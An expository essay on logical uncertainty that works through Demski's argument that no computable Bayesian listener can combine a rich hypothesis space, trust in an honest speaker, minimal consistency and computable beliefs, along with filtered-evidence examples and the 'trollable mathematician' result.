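# Logical uncertainty and hypotheses an agent cannot conceive of: can a bounded reasoner suspect perfect honesty?

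## Reasoning without knowing all the consequences

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already believes. Someone who knows how to compute pi but has not computed its millionth digit is logically uncertain about that digit. Standard probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to accommodate it. The problem is hardest for hypotheses that are easy to state but hard or impossible to compute with, such as "everything this speaker will ever say is true". Can an agent suspect that such a hypothesis is true when it cannot compute what the hypothesis predicts? Can it suspect a hypothesis that it cannot even state? Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, raised the matter in 2020, using the example of an honest speaker and a listener with limited computing power.

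### A bet on a digit of pi

Suppose an agent can choose between a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1, and a certain payment of 0.6. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that under Bayesian decision theory, the only rational choice is to compute the digit and take the larger payment. Probably nobody can carry out that computation. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance either, the first payment is worth 0.5 on average, and taking the 0.6 looks plainly rational, even though the standard theory doesn't recommend it.

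The complaint is old. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, conceded that his theory would oblige a person to compute a remote digit of pi before betting on it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking (1988), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, a reply first published in 1967, added cases where expense is not the issue because nobody knows an algorithm for the question, or because the person who has to decide doesn't know the one that others do. For some other questions no algorithm can exist, and these matter most for the honest speaker.

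Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, show why the usual rules of probability exclude logical uncertainty. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, since anything implies a mathematical truth. So a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, and φ gets probability 0. Either way, the rules don't allow a probability of 10%, the sensible figure for someone who has not done the calculation.

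This argument requires the agent to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. The agent can't avoid this requirement just by assigning a probability of 0.5 to a claim about an unknown digit and leaving the rest of the theory unchanged. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, gives an example of the problem. One of the statements "the googolth digit of pi is odd" and "the googolth digit of pi is even" is false; call it Q. In classical logic, a mathematical falsehood like Q implies every statement, including that the bettor will win $1 billion. An agent that gives Q a probability of 0.5 and respects all implications must therefore give winning a probability of at least 0.5, and so value the bet at $500 million or more.

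Attempts to model agents who are not logically omniscient tend to go too far, and Skipper and Bjerring review several in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. Hacking counted a statement as possible for a person if that person did not know it to be false. This permits doubt about remote digits, but also about the most trivial inference. The logician Jaakko Hintikka added "impossible worlds", in which the axioms of arithmetic hold and some consequence of them fails. If those worlds obey a weaker logic, the agent is omniscient about that logic, and if they obey none, the agent may be unable to reason at all. Skipper and Bjerring want a model of which inferences an agent can make with its resources.

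### What Bayes' rule needs

The assumption of omniscience also sits inside the ordinary formula for learning from evidence:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. To use the formula, a reasoner needs P(e | h), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and so must know what the hypothesis implies about the evidence.

Suppose an agent watches a box print bits and gives a probability of one half to each of two hypotheses: the box is printing the binary digits of pi from the googolth place onward, or it is tossing a fair coin. After ten bits, the coin hypothesis gives the printed sequence a probability of 1/1024. The pi hypothesis gives it 1 if the bits match the digits and 0 if they don't, so the new probability of the pi hypothesis is either 1024/1025 or zero. An agent that cannot compute the digits doesn't know which, even though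 it understands the pi hypothesis and could write the program in a few lines. If it treats the digits as random and uses 1/1024 for pi too, both hypotheses get the same factor, and the agent stays at one half however many bits it sees.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare Bayesian learning to a pair of scales on which each observation shifts the weights. An agent that doesn't know a belief's consequences doesn't know where to put the weights. It could put some on both sides and remove them as proofs come in, but Demski and Garrabrant report that its beliefs would then swing back and forth forever.

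### Computable, enumerable, inseparable

Some of these limits come from a lack of resources, while others are absolute. A set is *computable* if some program, given any candidate, always stops and correctly answers whether the candidate belongs to the set. The set of even numbers is computable. So is the set of places at which pi has an odd digit, even though checking the googolth place is infeasible in practice. A set is *tractable* if the agent can compute it with the resources it has.

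A set is *computably enumerable* if a program can list its members one by one. The computer programs that eventually stop form such a set. To list them, a machine can run the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, writing down each program when it stops. Every program that stops will eventually appear on the list. A program still missing after a year may stop later or never, and Alan Turing proved that no program can determine which in every case. The theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, behave the same way. A machine can list them by working through all possible proofs, but a sentence's absence from the list so far doesn't show that it has no proof.

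Two sets are *computably inseparable* if no program that always answers can answer yes for every member of the first and no for every member of the second, whatever it answers for everything else. For example, consider the set of programs that print 0 and stop, and the set of programs that print 1 and stop. Suppose a program S separated them. Let D be a program that runs S on D's own text, prints 1 if S answers yes or 0 if S answers no, and then stops. If S answers yes, D prints 1, so the correct answer was no. If S answers no, D prints 0, so the correct answer was yes. So S cannot exist.

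If PA is consistent, its theorems and the sentences it refutes are also inseparable. PA can prove the outcome of any computation that finishes, so a program that sorted sentences such as "D prints 0" would also sort the programs.

This means that no computable assignment of probabilities can respect everything that PA implies. Such an assignment would give 1 to each theorem and 0 to each refutable sentence, so the rule "answer yes if the probability is above one half" would separate the two sets. Demski and Garrabrant describe the remaining options as a distribution that no program can compute or one that is inconsistent with the theory. Demski's impossibility argument about an honest speaker uses the same fact.

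### Solomonoff's predictor and a world that is too big

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, is uncomputable. It assigns each string of data the probability that a universal computer, one that can run any program, would produce output beginning with that string if coin tosses supplied the program. A program n bits long turns up with probability 2^−n, so shorter programs carry more weight. Programs whose output contradicts the data are eliminated as the data arrive. Every computable predictor is in this mixture of programs with some starting weight w, so the mixture always gives the data at least w times the probability that predictor gave them. Its total loss in bits therefore never exceeds the predictor's by more than log₂(1/w). For a predictor with a 100-bit program, that limit is 100 bits, however much data arrives.

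This very strong guarantee depends on knowing what every program will print, including those that run forever and print nothing. Solomonoff's predictor is logically omniscient about its own hypotheses, and no computer can run it exactly.

Each hypothesis in the mixture is also complete: it gives a probability to every possible course of observations. Bayesians who want more than bounded loss usually assume that one of their hypotheses is true of the world, which they call realizability. An agent that is part of the world cannot safely assume this. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which alone would be as big as the agent. Without realizability, an agent may still predict fairly well, but its probabilities can oscillate forever, and its estimates of averages or hidden causes can be badly wrong.

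Making the agent bigger doesn't solve this problem. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a machine running inside an infinite world that can run any program. Such a world has more capacity than any agent within it. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The example also shows that having a short description of the world doesn't solve the problem. The rules of Life fit in a couple of sentences, but a cell's colour one step ahead depends on a block of 9 cells, two steps ahead on 25, and a thousand steps ahead on about four million. An agent could know the rules and even the starting position, but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. It would then have a true description of its world but still lack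 the corresponding complete hypothesis, because it could not supply the probabilities.

Self-reference can make logical omniscience impossible even when the size of the problem does not. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer with two options. The first pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. Suppose a logically omniscient agent always takes the option it knows is worth more. If it knows it will choose the first option, then the second is worth 1 and it takes the second. If it knows it will choose the second, then the second is worth 0 and it takes the first. Both cases contradict what the agent knows, so no such agent can exist.

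Idealised agents can get around this. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that acts on Solomonoff's mixture, is uncomputable, so its hypotheses leave out worlds that contain agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines agents whose hypotheses do include such worlds. These agents use reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about machines with access to the same device, and that answer at random where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. But Demski and Garrabrant had already noted that earlier agents with reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, so this approach does not help a bounded agent, which has limited time and memory.

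### Stating, pricing and acting

An agent's grasp of a hypothesis can involve three abilities, and the agent can have some without the others. It can *state* the hypothesis, which takes only a language with the right words. It can *assign a probability* to it, which we can picture as the price the agent would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the hypothesis is true. And it can *act on* the hypothesis, doing what would make sense if it were true.

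Anyone can state that the googolth digit of pi is odd, but assigning a sensible probability to that sentence requires a theory that allows for logical uncertainty. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, assign probabilities to mathematical sentences in the form of market prices.

In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent chooses among rules that each recommend an option and estimate its reward. The agent must keep testing any rule whose estimates continue to exceed its own, and may reject the rule only if the tests show that the rewards fall short of those estimates. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a bet on a binary digit of pi and a sure payment that varies, with later and later digits. Over a long series of these choices, it learns to take the bet when the sure payment is below 1/2 and refuse it when the payment is above 1/2. It does this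 without assigning a probability to "this digit is 1", although its estimated reward is close to being one. There is no guarantee that its early choices will be good.

In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a chess player who walks into a checkmate two moves away. He observes that the player knew every legal reply involved but had not put that information into a form that could guide the move. He doubts that it helps to say the player gave some probability to an impossible world in which the move was safe. If he is right, a better way of assigning probabilities will not fully explain bounded agents' mistakes, because part of the problem is retrieving what they already know.

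### Two ways to be inconceivable

Perfect honesty is the hypothesis that everything a speaker will ever claim is true. An agent may be able to state this hypothesis in one line and still have no way to compute what follows from it, because it covers every claim the speaker might make at any future time, and the truth of each.

The philosopher Daniel Garber proposed defining an agent's probabilities only over the sentences of a limited language suited to the problem at hand. Skipper and Bjerring illustrate this with a 17th-century physicist whose language had terms for Newtonian mechanics but none for quantum states. With enough computing time he could have worked out a remote digit of pi, but no amount of calculation in his own vocabulary would have produced the missing sentences about quantum mechanics. Skipper and Bjerring object that a restricted language is not the main reason people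 fall short of omniscience. That seems right for mathematics, but missing vocabulary is still a significant problem. Demski and Garrabrant hold that an agent in a realistic setting must be able to think of new possibilities, so it cannot have decided in advance what to do in every situation. Formal models of unawareness deal with agents that lack a proposition altogether, rather than agents that are unsure whether it is true.

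A bounded agent can also fall between these cases. If its designers let it consider only hypotheses that a fast program can evaluate, it can't consider perfect honesty, even if its language contains the words "every" and "true". It might still learn several weaker hypotheses, each with a time limit, and come to treat the speaker's claims much as a believer in perfect honesty would, without ever giving perfect honesty a probability. Demski found this unsatisfying, and possibly worrying for the alignment of AI systems with human intentions. He wanted an agent that could suspect perfect honesty and use approximations only when it had to calculate.

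## An honest speaker who recites theorems

The speaker in Demski's example says only true things, but she chooses which ones to say. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. The term also fits true information selected for any other reason. Bayesians have a standard method for learning from such evidence, but Demski argues that a listener with computable beliefs can't always follow it.

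### Three doors and a salesman

The Monty Hall problem illustrates the method. A game show has three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host knows where the car is and always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, tossing a coin to choose if both have goats. This time he opens door 3. Should the contestant switch to door 2?

If the contestant conditions on the fact "there is a goat behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 get a probability of 1/2 each, and switching makes no difference. But the contestant has learned something more specific, which is that the host *showed* a goat behind door 3. How likely he was to do that depends on where the car is:

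| Car is behind | Probability at the start | Chance that the host opens door 3 | Product | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So switching wins two times out of three.

The answer depends on the host's habits. If he opens door 3 whenever it has a goat, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2. If he opens door 3 only when he can't open door 2, the car is certainly behind door 2. The contestant sees the same goat behind door 3 in all of these cases.

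Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that might contain a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he doesn't have to say everything he knows. To put numbers on such a case, suppose that half of all boxes contain diamonds and that there are three kinds of mark, each of which appears independently on 60% of the boxes with diamonds and 40% of the empty ones. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, one of the three marks. If the buyer ignores how the arguer chose this fact, the probability of a diamond rises to 60%. But if the arguer would have pointed out whichever mark he could find, the buyer has learned only that the box has at least one mark. That is true of 93.6% of diamond boxes and 78.4% of empty ones, so the probability is about 54%. If the arguer then has nothing to add, the buyer can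 infer that the other two marks are missing, and the probability drops to 40%, below the original 50%, even though the arguer's one statement was true and favoured the diamond.

In both examples, the calculation uses the probability that the speaker would present this fact if a given hypothesis were true, so the listener has to reason about the procedure that selects the facts. Demski (2020) argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that this reasoning can be extremely difficult to compute, even if the procedure is so simple that the listener can predict what the speaker will say next.

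### Four properties that a listener can't combine

Demski imagines a Bayesian listener that hears an endless series of remarks. He considers four properties that we might want it to have:

1. It has a rich hypothesis space. For any computably enumerable set of statements, it gives some positive probability to the speaker listing that set.
2. It believes that the speaker is honest. P(X | the speaker claims X at time t) = 1 for every such claim to which it gives a positive probability.
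3. Its beliefs are minimally consistent. For every sentence X, P(X) + P(not-X) is at most 1.
4. Its beliefs are computable. A program can work out the probability of any sentence to any desired accuracy.

He claims that no Bayesian listener can have all four. He labels the claim "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and supports it with a proof sketch and notes on how to make it formal.

The first property is less demanding than it looks. The listener might consider only hypotheses that a fast program can evaluate, which rules out a speaker with slightly more computing power than the listener. But a speaker within this limit can still eventually state every member of any computably enumerable set, if she takes her time. She runs a program that lists the set, one step per remark. If the program has just printed a statement, she says it. Otherwise she says something trivial, such as "1 = 1". Each remark takes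 very little computation, though she may repeat "1 = 1" for a million years before she states a deep theorem.

Because a padded speaker always says something next, a listener can also compute predictions from a mixture of all such speakers, which it could not do with Solomonoff's mixture. So the listener can have the first property and still compute the probability of any remark at any particular time.

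The listener can't always compute whether the speaker will *ever* make a particular remark. Demski compares this to a friendship in which someone can predict each next moment quite accurately. Those predictions, extended far enough, might lead inevitably to a romance, but a person with limited foresight may not be able to see that now.

Minimal consistency requires very little logic. In Demski's formal notes, the listener's probabilities obey the usual laws over a space of events, and each arithmetical sentence corresponds to some event in that space. But the event for "A and B" need not be the overlap of the events for A and for B, and the event for "not-A" need not be everything outside the event for A, so the listener can fail to be logically omniscient. If Demski had required the events to match the logic of the sentences more closely, the beliefs would have been uncomputable from the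 start and the result uninteresting.

Some of the properties are easy to combine. A listener that gives every arithmetical sentence a probability of 1/2, no matter what it hears, has minimally consistent and computable beliefs about arithmetic. It can also have a rich hypothesis space for the speaker's remarks, but it never learns any arithmetic from her. The properties become hard to combine when the listener believes what she says.

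### Seven remarks

Suppose the speaker begins to list the theorems of PA in a particular order. Let H be the hypothesis that she will go on listing all of PA's theorems, and nothing else, in that order. The listener initially assigns a probability of 1% to H and the other 99% to a rival hypothesis under which each of her remarks has a probability of 1/2.

Every time the speaker makes the remark that H predicts, the rival's weight halves and H's weight stays the same. After n such remarks, the probability of H is

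P(H) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/2ⁿ) = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 99)

This is 64/163, or about 39%, after six remarks. After seven it is 128/227, or about 56%, and H is more likely than not.

Take any theorem T that the speaker hasn't stated yet. According to H, she will claim T at some definite point, which could be her 8th remark or her 10^100th. The listener must give probability at least 128/227 to her claiming T at that point, since this happens whenever H is true. By the second property, T is certain given that she claims it, so P(T) is also at least 128/227.

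If PA refutes a sentence S, then the negation of S is a theorem and has a probability of at least 128/227. By minimal consistency, S has a probability of at most 99/227, or about 44%.

So every theorem has a probability of at least 56%, and every refutable sentence has a probability of at most 44%. If the listener's beliefs were computable, we could write a program that estimates the listener's probability for any given sentence to within five percentage points and outputs "yes" if the estimate is above 50% and "no" otherwise. The estimate would be at least 51% for a theorem and at most 49% for a refutable sentence, so the program would always halt, with "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence. If PA is consistent, no such program can exist, because its theorems and its refutable sentences are computably inseparable.

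The gap between 44% and 56% means an approximate probability is enough. Without the gap, a program that calculates the probability digit by digit might never find out whether the exact value is above or below 50%.

The argument doesn't require anyone to make the seven remarks. If the listener's beliefs are computable before the speaker starts, then so are its beliefs conditional on any seven remarks it considers possible, because each conditional probability is one of its original probabilities divided by another. These conditional beliefs can't be computable if they have the other properties, so the listener's original beliefs can't be either.

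The listener can work out any particular remark on the speaker's list, but it doesn't know how long to wait for a given sentence. Suppose a program could take any sentence and calculate how many remarks the speaker would need to reach it if it were a theorem. We could then run her list that far and see whether the sentence had appeared, which would tell us whether it is a theorem. No program can decide this for every sentence, so there is no computable limit on how far down the list a given theorem might be.

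### Which order?

A listener will normally have more than one rival to H. Some take many remarks to eliminate, such as the hypothesis that the speaker will recite theorems for a thousand remarks and then start talking about the weather. But as n grows, there is less and less total weight on the rivals that agree with H for the first n remarks and depart from it later. H keeps its 1%, so eventually the surviving rivals have less than 1% between them and H passes 50%, though this may take more than seven remarks.

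This requires H to have positive weight. Demski noticed that his first property might not guarantee that. The property gives positive probability to the speaker listing the *set* of PA's theorems, but she could list them in infinitely many orders. A listener could divide its 1% among these orders so that no single one had positive weight, and the calculation above would not work. He suggested also requiring some particular enumeration to have positive weight, though he thought this made the definition less elegant.

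A commenter on the post argued that the addition is unnecessary if the hypotheses are programs. There are only countably many programs, so if those that list PA's theorems have a positive total weight, at least one of them must have positive weight. The commenter also explained why H would win under a preference for short programs. A program that lists theorems forever has a fixed length, while one that stops after n remarks usually has to contain the number n, so it gets longer as n grows. Demski agreed with this argument.

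### Can the listener be wrong about what she will say?

Another commenter questioned whether the listener must be right about PA. The listener could be 56% confident that the speaker is listing PA's theorems but mistaken about what they are. It might then assign a 1% probability to her claiming T and 99% to her claiming not-T, even though T is a theorem.

Demski replies that the laws of probability don't allow this. H is a program that produces a definite sequence of remarks, and T is one of them. If the listener gives H a probability above 50%, it must also give a probability above 50% to everything H implies, including T. The Bayesian model assumes that the listener has already worked out all of these implications.

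A third commenter described a listener that seems sensible. For a difficult sentence, it assigns a 70% probability to the sentence being a theorem that the speaker will eventually state, 20% to its being a non-theorem that she won't state, 5% to PA being inconsistent, and 5% to her doing something other than listing the theorems. If its judgments are well calibrated, then among the cases where PA is consistent and she lists the theorems, she will eventually state about 78% of such sentences (70 out of 90). But nobody can use these probabilities to sort theorems from non-theorems, so where is the contradiction?

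This listener is not a counterexample to Demski's result, because the result assumes that the listener's predictions obey the ordinary laws of probability, and this listener's don't. It gives at least 90% to the hypothesis that the speaker lists exactly the theorems of PA. If that hypothesis is a program with definite output, the laws require at least 90% for her eventually stating the sentence if it is a theorem, and at most 10% if it isn't. Around 70% breaks them either way, just as giving 10% to each possible value of an unknown digit of pi does. The commenter has therefore described an agent with logical uncertainty about what the speaker will say, which may be the kind of agent we want.

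### Is honesty the problem?

The commenter who had asked about mistaken listeners also doubted that the result had much to do with filtered evidence. The argument seems to require that the listener believes the speaker is honest and that, for anything she will ever say, the listener already thinks she will probably say it. The second requirement looks impossible by itself, whether or not she is honest, because a listener can't perfectly model a speaker without being bigger than her.

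Demski answered that each of his assumptions allows the listener's hypotheses to include a perfect model of the speaker. The padded speaker is slow enough for the listener to simulate, and the listener can predict her next remark without error.

Both of them have a point. After the seven remarks, the probability that she will *ever* claim a given sentence is at least 56% for a theorem and at most 44% for a refutable sentence. These bounds hold even if the listener has no opinion about her honesty, so this probability is already uncomputable. But the listener can predict her next remark, or her remark a thousand steps from now, without estimating what she will say in the whole of the future. If whatever she says is true, the listener can't always avoid that estimate, because the probability that she will ever say T is then a lower bound on the probability of T, and T may be a sentence of arithmetic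 about which the listener needs an opinion today.

A participant in the same discussion suggested that believing something means behaving optimally given that it is true. By this definition, the listener can believe H, since it can predict each remark as it comes. It can also believe that the speaker is honest, by accepting each remark once she has made it. But it can't act on both beliefs together, because it would have to accept today everything she will ever say, and no program can do that.

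The doubtful commenter ended up arguing instead that a listener can't update perfectly on "she said X" because it can't fully know why she said it. In the worst case, finding out would require knowing everything she will say in the future. Demski accepted this. He also conceded that his post was aimed more at orthodox Bayesians than at people who already knew the research on logical uncertainty. He thought it would be better to present the result to the latter group as a limit on Sam Eisenstat's earlier method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences.

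### Is it only a trick with logic?

One reader objected that the second and third properties already conflict, because the speaker could say X and later say not-X. Demski agreed that a dishonest speaker could force a contradiction on a listener that trusts her. But his result also covers a listener that never hears a contradiction and is sure it never will, and that listener's beliefs still can't be computable.

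The same reader suspected that believing whatever PA proves was paradoxical. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves X, then X" only when it already proves X. If PA could prove this for every X, it would prove everything, including contradictions. Demski pointed out that this restricts what PA can prove about itself. Someone outside PA can consistently believe that all of its theorems are true, and most mathematicians do.

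Demski says that PA is only a convenient example for the proof, and that the gap between predicting claims and judging their truth is very general. This is his reply to the objection that theorems may seem artificial, since ordinary speakers talk about the physical world. If we allow only very simple hypotheses with a finite number of states, the problem becomes computable but can still be intractable. He relates the problem to the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

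A causal model shows how this can happen. Suppose a speaker secretly picks two very large prime numbers, multiplies them and announces the product. A listener can easily simulate this procedure forwards, from the primes to the announcement. But if it hears the product and wants to know the last digit of the smaller prime, it has to work backwards, and nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to do that with numbers this large. The Monty Hall problem makes working backwards seem easier than it often is, because three doors are few enough to check one by one.

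### What counts as an observation

Demski also raises a worry about the standard method, in an imaginary dialogue between an orthodox Bayesian and a sceptic. The sceptic argues that if conditioning on X gives the wrong answer and we have to condition on "I observed X" instead, perhaps we should go further and condition on "I observed that I observed X". The Bayesian answers that an agent conditions only on its raw sensory input, such as the pixel values from a camera, and infers everything else from that.

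The sceptic replies that agents also learn by thinking. When an agent finishes a long calculation, it knows something new without having received any new sensory input. A Bayesian can handle this only by treating the calculation as a black box and its output as another observation. This seems to be a gap in the theory, but it is separate from the impossibility argument, which holds even if every observation is a remark by the speaker.

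### A speaker who might be wrong

Demski argues that the result is relevant even though nobody in real life is perfectly honest, because the listener only has to give perfect honesty some positive probability. We can then look at P(X | honesty) instead of P(X).

Suppose the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the speaker is perfectly honest, independently of H. After seven remarks, its overall probability for a theorem could be as low as 5.6%, and a refutable sentence could have a higher one, so these probabilities no longer separate theorems from refutable sentences. But conditional on her honesty, every theorem still has a probability of at least 56%, so the conditional probabilities do separate them and are therefore uncomputable. Each one is P(X and honesty) divided by P(honesty), which the listener could compute if it could compute both of those. So some of its beliefs are uncomputable,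 even though it thinks she is probably not perfectly honest.

Demski adds that the honesty condition is less unusual than it sounds, because the speaker's remarks stand in for the listener's observations, and the usual treatment of filtered evidence already assumes that observations are true. For example, Monty Hall can choose which goat to show, but only from the goats that are actually there.

The remaining, more radical objection is that all observations may be imperfect and an agent may not need a concept of perfect honesty. If the hypothesis of perfect honesty isn't in the listener's space of events, it has no probability, and the listener can't condition on it. Demski compares this to the view that zero is not a real probability. He accepts that the objection avoids his result, and although he doesn't find it appealing, he admits he has no strong argument against it.

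However, any fixed level of trust above one half eventually leads to the same contradiction. Suppose the listener thinks that any claim the speaker makes, at any time, is 99% likely to be true. After seven remarks, each theorem has a probability of at least 0.99 × 128/227, or 55.8%, and each refutable sentence has at most 44.2%, so the same program separates them. If the listener trusts each claim only 60%, the program works after eleven remarks, when H has a probability of 95% and each theorem has at least 57%.

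The listener can therefore escape the difficulty only if their trust falls to one half or lower for some of the speaker's possible claims, such as those she would make only in the very distant future. This is a much stronger doubt than admitting that nobody is perfect. Another commenter asked what happens if the speaker can lie. Demski guessed that the same difficulty would arise whenever observations carry enough information about the truth in the long run, but he wasn't sure how to state that condition. One way is to require that the listener's trust stay above some fixed level greater than one half.

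### What each way out costs

A Bayesian could give up the fourth property, computable beliefs. In Demski's dialogue, the orthodox Bayesian says the theory describes an ideal, which real agents can approach by correcting mistakes whenever they notice them. The sceptic answers that it matters how they correct them. If someone's rule of thumb overestimates how common prime numbers are, adding some composite numbers to the list of primes would make the list match the rule, but it would be a bad repair. An ideal that no program can follow gives a bounded agent no guidance on which repairs to make.

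Giving up the third property, minimal consistency, exposes the listener to a guaranteed loss. If it gives both X and not-X a probability of 56%, it will pay $1.12 for two $1 tickets, one on X and one on not-X, even though at most one can pay out. A commenter noted that people often break this rule with vague statements, since "I'm happy" and "I'm not happy" can each seem more than half right. But the sentences of arithmetic aren't vague, so vagueness can't excuse breaking the rule with them.

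Demski thinks that a computable agent with a rich hypothesis space has to be less Bayesian and tolerate some contradictions among its beliefs, which it can reduce over time. His model for this is logical induction. A logical inductor can take in the fact "there is a goat behind door 3" with no information about how the fact reached it. Demski expects it to learn the right response to Monty Hall anyway, because otherwise traders could keep making money from its mistakes. But he concedes that the standard Bayesian method remains compelling in practice, and that he has no realistic example in which it fails and another method does better.

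If the listener gives up the second property, it has to doubt some of what the speaker will say, even if she has never been wrong. One commenter proposed a listener that trusts her claims only up to a time limit, so that it never needs to look further ahead than it can compute. Demski regarded any weakening of honesty as a radical departure from the usual treatment of filtered evidence, in which observing X always implies X. Weakening honesty also means that the listener no longer has the simple hypothesis that everything she says is true.

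The remaining option is to give up the first property, a rich hypothesis space. A listener without one can trust the speaker completely and still have consistent, computable beliefs, but it can never learn to expect some patterns in her remarks. Eisenstat's method takes this option. According to Demski, a reasoner using it assumes that it will eventually observe any hidden law directly, and doesn't try to infer the law from its effects.

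## A mathematician who is shown proofs in a chosen order

Sam Eisenstat designed his method to solve a problem that Demski posed in 2016. In this problem, a reasoner has computable beliefs about mathematics and applies Bayes' rule to each theorem as someone proves it. Demski and Garrabrant noted that such beliefs can swing back and forth forever. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski argues that anyone who chooses the order of the proofs, whom he calls a troll, can control the swings. The troll never says anything false, but can make the reasoner nearly certain of an undecided sentence, then nearly certain of its negation, as many times as the troll likes.

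### One round in numbers

Learning what a claim implies can make the claim less believable. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that a solid ball can be split into a few pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may come to doubt the axiom, because they have ruled out every possibility in which the axiom is true and a ball can't be doubled this way.

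The troll uses the same effect, but with consequences unrelated to the claim. The simplest version of the argument, mostly due to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that a program can calculate the reasoner's probabilities exactly, that these probabilities respect the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not", and that no theorem of PA has probability zero. Let x be any sentence the reasoner is unsure about.

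1. The troll looks for a theorem t that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely if x is true. There must be one. Otherwise a program could use the probabilities given x to separate PA's theorems from its refutable sentences, as in the argument about the honest speaker.
2. The troll proves "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is, and anything implies a theorem.
3. The reasoner rules out the case in which x is true and t is false, and scales up the other cases to make 100%.

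For example:

| Case | Before | After the proof of "x implies t" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x true, t true | 20% | 28.6% |
| x true, t false | 30% | 0% |
| x false, t true | 25% | 35.7% |
| x false, t false | 25% | 35.7% |

The probability of x drops from 50% to 28.6%. Each round at least halves the odds of x, because x loses at least half its weight and not-x loses none.

If the troll had proved t instead, the reasoner would have ruled out both cases in which t is false, and the probability of x would have dropped only to 44%. So proving "x implies t" lowers the probability of x more than proving t would, even though it gives the reasoner less information. A later proof of t would reverse the extra drop, but the troll can always start another round, because the reasoner's new beliefs are computable too. Seven rounds are enough to lower the probability of x from 50% to below 1%.

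To raise the probability of x, the troll lowers the probability of not-x in the same way. Suppose some other theorem has a 30% probability given not-x. Proving that not-x implies this theorem raises the probability of x from 28.6% back up to 57.1%. PA neither proves nor refutes some sentences, and the troll can keep moving their probabilities up and down forever, with swings that come closer and closer to 0 and 1.

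Demski points out that the troll can also make the reasoner arbitrarily wrong about a sentence that someone will eventually prove or refute. This may matter more than what the reasoner believes about sentences nobody can settle, because it may have to act on the wrong belief in the meantime.

### Predicting the troll doesn't help

In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, also from 2016, Demski sketches an argument that a reasoner can't protect itself by learning to predict the troll. Prediction might seem to help because a reasoner hardly changes its beliefs when it hears an announcement it expected with near certainty. But suppose a troll works through all the theorems of PA in some simple order and proves that x implies the first, then the second, and so on. These proofs never take weight from not-x. Each one multiplies the weight of x by the probability of the next theorem, given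 x and the theorems already used. The product of all these factors is the probability, given x, that all of PA's theorems are true.

For a computable reasoner, that probability must be zero. If it were 30%, then at some point the theorems already used would have a joint probability of just over 30%. Given x and those theorems, every remaining theorem would be almost certain, and a program could again separate the two sets. So the weight of x shrinks towards zero, even if the reasoner has far more computing power than the troll.

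A reasoner that already knows all the theorems the troll presents learns nothing from them, so the troll can't affect it. But the reasoner must have proved those theorems in some order, and Demski's real concern was that its own search for proofs might find them in a bad one. The troll stands for such an order, and mathematicians might be "trolling themselves" if they happen to prove theorems in an unlucky order.

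### True calculations, badly chosen

The problem also arises without Bayesian reasoning or formal proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers an estimation method that treats quantities as unrelated until a calculation shows otherwise. If the method has to estimate the sum of a thousand terms, each +1 or −1 with no visible pattern, its first estimate is 0. If someone then calculates only the 500 or so positive terms, the estimate climbs to about 500, although every calculation was correct. For some infinite sums with a finite total, an adversary can push the estimate as high or as low as they like, however many terms the method has already been given. Even a proof that the quantity lies between −1 and 1 doesn't fix this, because the estimate can keep oscillating between those limits.

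Letting two opponents choose the calculations doesn't fix it either. Suppose a sum has 300 terms, 100 of them +2 and 200 of them −1, so the total is 0. One debater wants a high estimate and the other a low one, and they take turns revealing a term. After 100 turns each, the estimate is 200 − 100 = 100, because the first debater had larger terms to reveal. The paper concludes that a robust estimate would require reasonable beliefs about how the arguments were selected.

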